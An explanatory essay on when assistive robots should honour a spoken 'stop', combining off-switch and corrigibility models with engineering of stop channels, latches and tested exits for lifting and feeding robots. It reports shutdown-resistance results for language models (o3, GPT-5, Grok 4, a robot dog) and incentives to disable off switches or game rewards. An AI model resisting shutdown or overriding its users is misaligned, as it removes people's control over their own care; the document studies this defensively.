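The values in the next table are invented. For "stop", W includes both the injury that continuing may cause and the wrong of handling someone against her will.

| Order | R | W | How sure the robot must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carry the soup over here", with a baby on the floor | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| "Stop", when the robot can only cut the power | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| "Stop", when it can lower her gently | 3 | 50 | 94% |

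A slight suspicion is enough to justify refusing to carry the soup, but the robot needs much stronger evidence to justify refusing to stop. The better its ways of stopping, the stronger that evidence has to be. A maker could lower the required confidence to 50 percent by leaving out the gentle stop, but machinery law does not allow a robot that can stop only by dropping someone.

The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the robot to continue. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a machine should justify a refusal by showing why no other decision was possible, and support a refusal on safety grounds with a safety analysis. For a robot that refuses to stop, this means showing that it could not have held the woman, lowered her or stopped in some other controlled way. The maker has to show this with tests in advance, because nobody can examine a safety analysis while a robot is holding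 them in the air.

They also want users to be able to overrule a machine. In their summary, they let a user overrule a refusal that protects only her, but not one that protects other people. But when they discuss examples, they give the user no choice if obeying her would directly and seriously harm her. These two rules give opposite answers for the guide dog at the crossing.

The more permissive rule suits "stop" better, but their procedure for overruling the robot doesn't, because the user has to show that she is authorised and accept liability for the result. A frightened woman halfway out of a chair can't do either, and making her try would take longer than finishing the lift. If the robot has mistakenly kept going after the first "stop", a second should be enough to overrule it.

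### A robot that bears someone's weight

This is the example a maker is most likely to raise, but a controlled stop already avoids the danger. The robot must not go limp while lifting the woman, but it can hold her in place or lower her.

Unlike "stop", "let go" is an order to act. The robot may refuse to let go in mid-lift, but it should still stop the lift, because "let go" clearly includes "stop".

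Two of Briggs and Scheutz's examples show the same thing when the order is changed to "stop". If the owner says "stop" while the robot is pouring oil, the robot has to turn the bottle upright, because if it froze, the oil would keep pouring until the bottle was empty. If the passenger says "stop" on black ice, hard braking may make the car skid. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car going 50 km/h needs nearly 100 metres to stop, so it should start braking gently at once. Neither danger justifies finishing the pour or driving on to the office.

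### A "stop" shouted by a stranger

A robot should check that a person has authority before it starts or restarts on their order, but not before it stops. The prankster in the park had no right to send the care robot for a pizza, and by the same reasoning he has no right to stop it. But he may have seen a danger, so the robot should treat his "stop" like a carer's, pause if it can hold still safely, and let the user decide what happens next.

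This does give strangers some power to harass people. Suppose a man is walking home in an exoskeleton and teenagers keep shouting "stop" at it. After the first pause, he should be able to tell it to ignore them. If he is trying to get away from someone, even one pause could be dangerous, so he should also be able to set it beforehand to obey only his voice in the street. In both cases the robot ignores strangers because its user wants it to, which gives little support to letting a robot ignore its user.

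### A "stop" that would harm someone else

The robot can often protect other people and still stop. If it is pushing a woman's wheelchair through a fire exit and she says "stop" in the doorway, it can halt just outside so that the people behind her can get out.

A harder case adapts an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, in which a nurse robot declines to fetch one patient's water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. Suppose the robot is already taking a defibrillator to the second patient when the first calls out "stop, I asked for water". Even a controlled stop would leave the second patient without the defibrillator, so the robot should carry on if its path is clear.

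The robot does override the man's "stop" here, but it is helping someone else and isn't touching him. If it had been lifting him when the alarm sounded, it would have had to put him down first. To comply with machinery law, the maker would probably have to specify whose spoken "stop" counts as a command during an emergency run, and keep a physical stop button that works for everyone.

### A "stop" on the tram tracks

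In another case, similar to the guide dog's, the danger is to the user herself. A self-driving wheelchair is taking a woman across tram tracks at 1 metre per second. She says "stop" when it has 1.5 metres to go, and a tram 25 metres away is approaching at 30 km/h. The tram will arrive in 3 seconds. The wheelchair can clear the tracks in 1.5 seconds if it keeps going, but it would have to brake before reversing, which would take longer.

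Moving off the tracks and then halting is a controlled stop. But if she shouts "stop" again during those 1.5 seconds, obeying could kill her, so the wheelchair should keep going and say "tram". This overrides her, but she probably hasn't seen the tram, and its passengers could be hurt too. If the wheelchair is wrong about the tram, she has travelled 1.5 metres further than she wanted, so even a modest chance of a collision justifies continuing. Once the wheelchair is clear of the tracks, it has no reason to go further, even if her front door is only ten metres away.

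## What do formal models of obedience show?

The wheelchair on the tram tracks may carry on because it has information that the woman lacks. Researchers study such situations with small mathematical models in which a machine either obeys a person or acts on its own estimate of what is good for them. The models leave out most of what happens in a real lift, but they show which assumptions an argument for obeying or disobeying depends on.

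### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

The action has a utility U, which measures how good the result is for the human. The robot's only goal is to make this number as high as possible. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't know it and has only a probability for each possible value. If the robot is off, the utility is 0.

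| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since this is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than either average:

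E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over all the values that U might have, weighted by their probabilities.

In a lift, the action is the rest of the movement, and switching the robot off corresponds to saying "stop". Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the woman wants to stand, in which case finishing the lift has a utility of +4, and a 0.4 chance that the lift is hurting her, in which case it has a utility of −1. Stopping has a utility of 0. If the robot carries on regardless, the expected utility is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0. If it leaves the decision to her, the expected utility is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because she stops the lifts that hurt her.

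The difference of 0.4 is the value of her information. The robot gains from waiting whenever it believes U could be positive or negative, even if it is fairly confident that she wants to stand. But it has to treat her decision as evidence about U. If it models a "stop" as a random event, it never expects waiting to beat the better of the other two choices.

### Adding a halting cost

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of being off to 0 "without loss of generality", which is valid because any outcome can serve as the zero point. But a utility of 0 does not mean that stopping does no harm. A halt can leave the woman in a half-squat, and it also matters whether she knows this when she says "stop".

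The following extension is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose halting has a utility of −3 and the rest of the example is unchanged. Carrying on regardless is still worth 2.0. A user who knows the utility of halting accepts the painful lift, because −1 is better than −3, so obeying her is also worth 2.0. A user who doesn't know the utility of halting says "stop" whenever the lift hurts, so obeying her is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

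If the painful lift is worse, with a utility of −6, carrying on regardless is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. Both users now say "stop" when the lift hurts, and obeying either of them is worth 1.2.

| Policy | Painful lift is −1 | Painful lift is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | 2.0 | 0 |
| Obey a user who knows the halting cost | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Obey a user who does not know it | 1.2 | 1.2 |

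Overriding the informed user never helps, however large the loss c from halting. The earlier argument still works with −c in place of 0, since E[max(U, −c)] is at least as large as E[U].

The user's ignorance of the halting cost might justify one. In the first column, the robot would gain 0.8 by ignoring a woman who doesn't know what stopping will do to her. In general, ignoring her helps only if the average harm of continuing in cases where she says "stop" is smaller than the halting cost. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a related result by Garber and colleagues, who showed that private information can lead even an agent that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown.

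Telling her removes this reason if there is time. Suppose the delay from a short warning subtracts 0.5 each time she says "stop". If the painful lift has a value of −1, she changes her mind, and the policy is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8. This is most of what an override would have achieved, without overriding her. If the painful lift has a value of −6, she insists, and the policy is worth 1.0, slightly less than the 1.2 from obeying at once. A carer can avoid this loss by explaining before the lift what stopping is like at each stage.

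A gentler stop also makes obedience the better choice. If a powered hold reduces the loss from halting to 0.5, obeying the uninformed user is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2, which is more than carrying on is worth in either column.

The utilities so far count only the physical results. If being handled against her will is also bad for her, and this counts as −2, then carrying on in the first column is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is no longer better than obeying the uninformed user.

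### A user who cannot afford to say "stop"

The informed user who puts up with a painful lift hasn't really agreed to it. She stays silent because stopping would hurt more. If stopping were harmless, the lift would be worth 2.4 to her instead of 2.0. A robot could score perfectly on obedience here because she never tells it to stop.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a loophole in which a machine can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that the user would be worse off without it. A lifting robot could do this without any plan to deceive, by hurrying through the early part of the lift, when stopping is easy.

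To close the loophole, they require the machine to be "cautious", meaning that the user's expected utility after a shutdown is never below a neutral level. The machine must also always shut down when told to, and it must ensure that the user is "vigilant", meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given the information she has. They prove that a machine that meets all three requirements leaves the user at or above the neutral level on average. This guarantee holds even if a vigilant user also asks for unnecessary shutdowns.

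The lifting robot with a halting cost of 3 isn't cautious. In this framework, the maker should fix the stop before anyone discusses whether the robot may ignore it, as machinery law also requires.

Obedience doesn't include caution, so caution has to be a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, counts an off switch as functional if an agent that waits for the human and receives an "off" ends up off. A robot that went limp and dropped the person it was holding would pass that test.

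Vigilance is harder to achieve in care. A woman who has fainted can't tell the robot to stop, and one who can't see its hand slipping doesn't know that she should. The robot can warn a user that its hand is slipping, but it needs another safeguard for when she is unconscious.

### Users who make mistakes

People also say "stop" when continuing would be better for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. They add that this argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability that leaves their reasoning intact. This matters for assistive robots, because most people who need help to stand up can judge whether the help is hurting them.

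To model mistakes, they assume that the human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is always right, and when β is very large she decides almost at random. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

Suppose stopping is harmless, a good lift has a utility of +4 and a painful one has a utility of −1. A user with β = 1 would stop only 2 percent of the good lifts and let 27 percent of the painful ones continue. Leaving the decision to her is then worth 2.25, compared with 2.0 for carrying on regardless. At β = 2, she would stop 12 percent of the good lifts and let 38 percent of the painful ones continue. Leaving the decision to her is then worth 1.96, so carrying on is slightly better in the model.

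If the painful lift is worth −6, however, leaving the decision to the same user is worth 2.0 and carrying on is worth 0. In this model she rarely misses serious pain, so her word is very informative when the stakes are high. That may be too optimistic, since a frightened person can also make her worst mistakes at those times.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for how much it gains by waiting:

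Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability that she allows the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her decisions follow her interests closely. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random.

A designer could therefore make a robot more obedient by making it less certain, but this can also make it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A robot with no information about what its user wants has no basis for proposing an action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about uncertainty. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables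 its off switch, but if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### Robots that learn what their users want

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from its user's orders. At each step the user gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Each possible action has features, which in a lift might be speed, height and pressure on the arm, and the user's preferences are weights on these features. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under those estimates.

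A robot's autonomy advantage is how much better it does than a robot that obeys blindly. If the user always gives the best order, the ideal robot obeys every time. If she sometimes gets it wrong, it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are weaker evidence of them.

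Their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, confirm this as long as the robot's model is right. If the model lacks features that matter to the user, the robot can do worse than if it obeyed blindly. It also disobeys more often than it should, because it treats orders it can't explain as mistakes. Extra features do much less damage. They make the robot more obedient, and it still learns the right preferences in the end.

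A lifting robot's model will almost certainly lack some relevant features, such as a woman's trapped nerve or her embarrassment that her skirt has ridden up. If she says "stop" for one of these reasons, the robot will detect only a smooth lift, and its model will not be able to explain the order.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot's model of its user's preferences is missing something. A robot that picks the preferences under which its user's orders are most likely will obey a first order if any preferences in its model could make that order the best one. If many first orders fail this test, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should just obey. In simulation, a robot that used its first ten orders for this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing. Milli and colleagues conclude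 that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The halting-cost example partly supports this advice. Suppose the robot believes a painful lift has a utility of −1, but because of the nerve the true value is −6. If the woman doesn't know the halting cost of 3, the robot expects to gain 0.8 by overriding her but actually loses 1.2. Overriding her is worthwhile only if the chance that the robot's model is wrong in this way is below 40 percent. If she does know the halting cost, the robot gains nothing by overriding her when its model is right and still loses 1.2 when it is wrong, so it should obey.

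The advice to err towards obedience fails when stopping is very harmful and the user doesn't know it. If the harm from stopping is 10, obeying her is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, while carrying on is worth 2.0 or 0. Milli and colleagues' results don't cover this case well, because their simulated user makes random errors, whereas a user who doesn't know about the harm makes the same error every time. The advice is therefore good only for a robot that can stop gently.

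### Evidence or decision?

In all these models except Carey and Everitt's, the robot obeys because the user's command is evidence of what is good for her. If the robot could learn this another way, it would lose that reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point and adds that deference also depends on how well calibrated the agent is.

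A lifting robot can also learn about the woman's comfort from sources such as force sensors, cameras and records of earlier lifts. Better sensors could therefore make it less obedient, even though she would have the same right to refuse the lift. The off-switch game represents her "stop" only as evidence about her comfort, but the order is also a decision about her own body.

Carey and Everitt come closer to representing the decision. They describe a machine that works out what its user wants and shuts down whenever it should, but disobeys her instructions. It may serve her well, but it fails as soon as she wants to be obeyed. They prove that a machine that always obeys and ensures her vigilance leaves her no worse off than a shutdown would, even if her preferences change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

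### Robots with the wrong goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and that how to build such an agent is unsolved. A care robot might instead maximise the number of lifts it completes, because its maker could measure that.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider machines whose goals may be wrong. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They doubt that uncertainty is enough to make a system corrigible. For example, a system programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

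Formal models of obedience are used to search for a scoring rule that makes a system shut down on command without trying to influence whether the command comes. Suppose a lifting robot gets 10 points for a completed lift. If it gets only 2 points for stopping on command, it can score more by talking loudly enough to drown out the user, while a reward of 20 points would give it a reason to pinch her until she says "stop". The obvious remedy is to give the robot the same expected score whether or not the user tells it to stop, a method called utility indifference.

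But a system with this rule has no reason to keep its stop function working. In an example from Soares and colleagues, such a system writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't make the machinery halt on command if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. Similarly, a care robot's planning software might choose a gripper routine that nobody can interrupt because it is slightly faster.

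They also ask what shutting down means in the middle of a job. A machine that is constructing a building could let go of its heavy equipment at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which might keep parts of the machine running for days. They offer no general solution, and regard defining safe shutdown as a difficult problem in its own right. Safe shutdown is much easier to define for a lift, because its designer can list the few places where the woman can safely come to rest.

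### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can also learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

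In their solution, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's own choice of actions with a prescribed one, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all movement. A lifting robot could be prescribed to lower the woman into her chair. The robot then learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, already does this in the limit, because it estimates an action's value from the best step that could follow. Another method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates unless designers modify it.

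The proofs for this solution allow the robot to ignore the stop button some of the time during training so that it can explore, though the chance that it obeys rises towards certainty. This is acceptable in a simulation or with a dummy, but not with a person in the robot's arms.

A care robot should also learn from "stop". If a woman stops every lift when the robot's hand reaches her left shoulder, it should put its hand somewhere else next time. But a simple penalty for each recognised "stop" would reward the robot both for lifting more gently and for lifting when the television is too loud for it to hear her. It is probably safer to let people review the stops and choose what the robot changes.

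### Do machines behave like the models?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is sceptical about how much such models show. He addresses arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe, but some of his points also apply to household robots. He defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may differ between them. He also argues that current technical solutions reduce performance considerably, so it matters whether machines really resist shutdown.

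Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain assumptions an agent that prefers the outcome without a shutdown will reliably try to prevent one. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. A robot could likewise be designed to prefer finishing a lift in general, but to prefer stopping once the user has said "stop".

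The most comprehensive test he discusses used language models rather than robots. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of cases. When the instructions told them to allow it, the figure fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instructions put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it 2 percent of the time.

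Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake and that the models had orders to finish the task. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The behaviour may therefore come more from unclear priorities than from any drive to survive. A lifting robot controlled by a language model would face the same conflict whenever someone had told it to help the woman up and she then said "stop". Its instructions should specify which order takes priority, but a 2 percent failure rate would be far too high if the robot relied on them alone.

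## How can a stop be made both reliable and safe?

Designers can build a care robot's stop outside its language model, so that stopping doesn't depend on how the model ranks its instructions. This usually takes three layers. A separate channel carries the stop to the motors without passing through the robot's AI. A supervisor latches the stop, so the robot stays stopped until a person releases it. A task planner keeps a tested exit from every phase of the task, so the robot can reach a safe state from wherever it halted.

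Suppose a man says "stop" while a feeding robot is bringing a spoon to his mouth. The channel detects the word and the arm brakes. The supervisor then blocks the rest of the delivery, even if the AI keeps sending commands for it. The planner looks up the exit for this phase, which is to hold the spoon level and, if he stays silent, take it back to the plate. The robot brings him food again only when he asks.

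| Layer | What it can guarantee if it works | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stop channel | A crash or delay in the AI does not hold up a stop | That the channel detects every stop |
| Latching supervisor | The robot does not start again by itself | That the user is safe while the robot stands still |
| Planner with tested exits | The robot has a way to a safe state that worked in tests | That the room still matches the tests |

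### A stop that does not pass through the AI

VoiceGuard, the voice system that Xiao and Cossovich built for a wheelchair-mounted arm, has a separate channel of this kind. For an ordinary request, the user says a wake phrase, and a language model in the cloud turns the request into a structured command. A rule-based program checks the command, and a second model moves the arm. "Stop" and "pause" skip these steps. A detector on the user's laptop listens for them all the time, without a wake phrase, and signals the arm's controller directly, so the user can still stop the arm if the internet connection fails.

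In 20 trials, someone said "stop" while the arm was approaching a target, and the arm halted every time. The median delay was 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint. The ordinary route was less reliable. It responded correctly to 55 of 60 spoken commands and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Detecting one word is much easier than interpreting commands, which is a good reason to have a separate program do it.

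Twenty successes are still weak evidence. A detector that missed 14 percent of stops would catch 20 in a row about one time in twenty. Xiao and Cossovich would need about 300 stops without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that their detector misses fewer than 1 percent. Only lab members took part, and a study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review. The detector may do worse with slurred speech, and the published tests don't cover how often it halts the arm by mistake.

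The delay is also longer for the user, because saying the word takes about half a second. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s would travel about seven centimetres from when the user starts speaking until it stops.

A stop channel can also fail unnoticed, for instance if a cable comes loose. One remedy is to let the robot move only while it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a feeding robot that works this way in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. Sixty times a second, a small program checks, among other things, that the force sensor and the emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If every check passes, the program sends the signal. The robot stops moving if no signal arrives for half a second.

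Half a second allows for about 30 missed messages, so a brief network fault doesn't interrupt the meal. But if the checking program crashes, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s can travel another five centimetres before it begins to brake.

### A stop that lasts

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, describe a supervisor for a humanoid robot that hands instruments to a surgeon in a simulated operating room. It monitors the robot's own sensors for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking. If it detects any of these, it ends the current movement and blocks all further ones, whatever the planning software requests. The rule is

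ℓₜ = eₜ ∨ (ℓₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬rₜ)

where ℓ means that the stop is on, e that a detector reports a fault now, and r that a recovery signal has come from outside. The stop is on at time t if there is a fault at that moment, or if it was already on and no recovery signal has arrived. If someone sends the signal while the fault is still present, the robot stays stopped.

The supervisor does not respond to a spoken "stop". A care robot would need the user's command as another input, s:

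ℓₜ = sₜ ∨ eₜ ∨ (ℓₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬rₜ)

In five trials with a hazard that the cameras could not see, the robot responded protectively every time with the supervisor on and 40 percent of the time with it off. If these figures come from five trials each, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. More strikingly, the force sensors produced a response in about 20 milliseconds, whereas the vision-language model that watched for unsafe closeness took 4.8 seconds. Jia and colleagues warn that the comparison is not exact because the two had different triggers. Even so, a robot lifting at 10 centimetres a second could finish the lift in 4.8 seconds.

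A supervisor that blocks every movement is unsuitable for a robot holding a person, because it would also prevent the robot from lowering her into the chair. The latch should block the task but still allow the exit the planner has prepared for that phase.

How a stop is released should depend on what caused it. The user can release an ordinary spoken stop with a clear new request. If a carer had to come and reset the robot each time the user said "stop" before a sneeze, the user would soon avoid the word. After a fault or a press of the emergency button, a person should check the robot before it moves again.

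### A way out of every phase

*FEAST* (2025) describes a feeding robot whose users can change its behaviour in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into changes to the robot's program, but the only steps it can add are pausing, waiting for a gesture and retracting. The robot may retract only from positions where the designers have tested the movement, so a user can ask it to move away after each bite without triggering an untested movement. The user also has a customisable button and a separate emergency stop button.

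The feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues describe moves between four named positions: above the plate, resting, facing the user and at the mouth. These are natural places for an exit to end. When users pause the robot, it offers several options for what to do next.

A tested exit can become unsafe when objects around the user are moved. One of the researchers on the project, who has quadriplegia, used this robot at home for ten meals over five days. He had a mouth joystick near his face and often a laptop in front of him, and he adjusted the robot's resting position to keep it well away from the laptop. An exit tested in the laboratory might have hit the laptop. The robot should therefore retest its exits, slowly and with an empty spoon, whenever someone changes a position or moves an object.

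The robot should also have a way out planned before it starts each phase. At some of the home meals, the planning software rejected every route to the food because each would have turned a joint too far. This is only an inconvenience at the plate, but if it happened with the spoon at the man's lips, the spoon would stay there while the software searched for a route. Retracing the path the arm has just taken is usually a good way out, because the arm has already fitted through that space.

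### Who can reach the button?

Even a reliable stop control is no use to a person who cannot operate it. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot for twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man with no movement or feeling in his hands. He steered it with sleeves that picked up faint signals from his forearm muscles. The robot's run-stop button was on its head, where a researcher or carer could press it, and a researcher stayed nearby. The robot's arm once touched his torso because of a steering error, but did not injure him. The motors were set to stop when they met too much resistance, but he could not have pressed the button himself.

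He did have other ways to stop the robot. A voice command ended gesture control, and when the robot drove from room to room, it followed its route only while he kept signalling. The software also treated an uncertain muscle signal as "rest". When a robot moves only while the user signals, the user can stop it by relaxing, which is useful for someone who cannot reach for anything. This would be tiring during a meal, though, because he would have to keep signalling through every bite.

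Other projects put the button closer to the user. In *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*, Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) placed the button beside the user's head. For users who could not move their heads, an experimenter sat by the robot with a switch that cut its power.

In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, the robot's web page became one large stop button while the arm was moving, so users didn't have to aim. This helps someone with a tremor, but the command still travels through the web page and a server, so the button should supplement a direct stop device rather than replace one.

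The position of the stop button can create problems. At the home meals, the emergency stop was one of the objects near the user's face that the arm had to avoid. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), participants had the button in their hands or on a side table, but all six were non-disabled, so the study doesn't show whether someone who needs to be fed could have used it in either place.

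Nanavati and colleagues found that people who used voice control or a mouth joystick could not operate the feeding robot while they were talking or chewing. A user who relies on speech would therefore be unable to stop the robot with food in their mouth, when they may need to most. That user needs a second device, such as a switch beside the head, though a severe spasm could prevent them from both speaking and reaching the switch.

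### Why the AI should not decide whether to honour a stop

An AI that has misjudged a lift will probably misjudge the stop too, so a stop that needs its approval is a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

Deciding also takes time. In *RoboAssist*, the planning software needed 1.2 seconds on average to revise its plan after a changed request, not counting speech recognition. A robot lifting at 10 centimetres a second would raise the woman another 12 centimetres in that time.

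An AI with a task to finish may also resist the stop. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes similar behaviour in the maths-problem tests to unclear task priority. Whatever the cause, a designer can avoid the problem by giving the model no control over the stop channel or the latch.

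The AI can still trigger stops itself, for example when a camera shows a child running towards the arm, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one. VoiceGuard's checking program follows a similar rule and rejects any new task while an interruption is active.

The AI may also have information about dangers that the stop channel can't detect, such as a hot pan behind the arm. Before anyone says "stop", it can use this information to choose an already tested exit that avoids the pan. When the command comes, the robot takes that exit without any further planning.

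### A stop plan for a feeding robot

The following plan uses illustrative speeds and distances to show how the layers could work together over a single bite. The arm moves at 10 centimetres a second between the plate and the face, 5 near the lips and while leaving the mouth, and 2 while entering it. The delay is the time from the end of the word or the press of a button until the arm stops its current movement. It equals the distance the spoon may still travel divided by its speed.

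| Phase | First response | Longest delay | Ask the user? | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the spoon | Halt and hold still | 0.5 s (5 cm) | Once, after halting | The user |
| Approaching | Halt and keep the spoon level | 0.3 s (3 cm) | Once, after halting | The user |
| Spoon at the lips | Stop, back away 5 cm and hold | 0.2 s (1 cm) | Once, when the spoon is clear | The user |
| Spoon in the mouth | Stop pushing, move with the head, then draw the spoon out slowly | 0.1 s (2 mm) | Not until the spoon is out | The user, after a carer's check if there was choking or injury |
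| Withdrawing | Stop pulling, move with the head, then continue out slowly | 0.1 s (5 mm) | Not until the spoon is out | The user, after a carer's check if there was choking or injury |

Holding still is no longer safe at the mouth, so the responses change there. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes what a human carer does when the person being fed has a muscle spasm. If the head jerks forwards as the utensil approaches, the carer quickly pulls the utensil back. If the utensil is already in the mouth, the carer lets it move with the head, because a spoon held rigidly could injure the person.

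Their own robot switches between two ways of controlling the arm. One moves the utensil towards a target, while the other yields to any force from the mouth. The robot chooses between them by classifying each contact as an accidental bump, a spasm, a bite or the tongue guiding the utensil. It fed 13 people with various disabilities, although the classifier was trained on data from six people without mobility limitations.

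The classifier uses a tenth of a second of data, which would take up the whole permitted delay in the mouth. The arm therefore has to be set to yield to force before the spoon goes in, without waiting for the robot to recognise a problem. A spoken "stop" would also be too slow while the spoon is in the mouth, even if the user could speak. VoiceGuard's median delay of 0.21 seconds would be acceptable while the spoon is approaching but slightly too long at the lips. Halving the spoon's speed there would double the permitted delay to 0.4 seconds.

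*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) divides the time in the mouth into entry and exit, with a separate controller for each. The robot normally switches from entry to exit when it detects a bite. A "stop" during entry should also trigger this switch, whether or not the user has taken the food. During exit, the spoon may have caught on a tooth, so the robot should respond to a "stop" by not pulling until the force drops. If the spoon remains caught, the robot should keep yielding and call a carer.

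The plan also needs a part that works if the software fails. Gordon and colleagues designed a utensil holder with a deliberate weak point. If the force on the tip is too great, the holder breaks and leaves only the soft silicone tip in the mouth. They report that it never had to break during feeding inside the mouth.

The robot can wait to ask until the spoon is out, because a user with a full mouth can't answer. Even then, a nod or a button press should be enough of an answer. After a stop, the latch has to switch off any automatic setting that could restart the meal, until the user asks for another bite. For example, the robot that Nanavati and colleagues built has an optional setting that lets it move to the mouth as soon as it detects a face at the expected distance. If that setting stayed on after a stop, a man who had said "stop" and turned away would get the spoon as soon as he turned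 back.

### What to measure

Someone testing an assistive robot's stop should record at least the following:

- the time to standstill, from both the start and the end of the command, with the slowest result as well as the median
- missed stops, as a share of all the user's attempts to stop the robot
- false stops, per meal or per hour of use
- harm after halting, such as spills, pain, pressure or a fall, until the user is in a safe state
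- how often the robot moved after "stop", for how long and for what purpose

Small failure rates add up with daily use. If a user stops the robot twice at each of three meals a day, a robot that misses 1 percent of stops will miss one about every 17 days. The tests should also include difficult cases, such as a user with slurred speech or a full mouth, a loud television, or a crashed planner. Testers should switch off one layer at a time, as Jia and colleagues did with their supervisor, because a working layer can hide a fault in another.

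False stops can also frustrate users and lengthen meals. In *WAFFLE* (2025), an earlier paper on the feeding robot that pauses while its user is busy, one participant complained that the robot held food back while they were talking, although they wanted the next bite. Meals with these robots are already slow. In the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, the five outside participants took 51 to 57 minutes to eat. One false stop of ten seconds per bite would add five minutes to a meal of 30 bites.

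*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes lowering the fault detector's sensitivity to avoid false alarms during a study in which an experimenter was always ready to stop the robot. At home, a carer might make the same adjustment with nobody ready to stop it. Testers should therefore measure missed and false stops at the same sensitivity setting, preferably the one people are still using after a month.

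Because a controlled stop may include some movement, the log should record braking, the planned exit and any continuation of the task separately. If it recorded only how long the robot kept moving after the command, a robot that took four seconds to lower the woman into her chair would seem less obedient than one that kept lifting her for another second.
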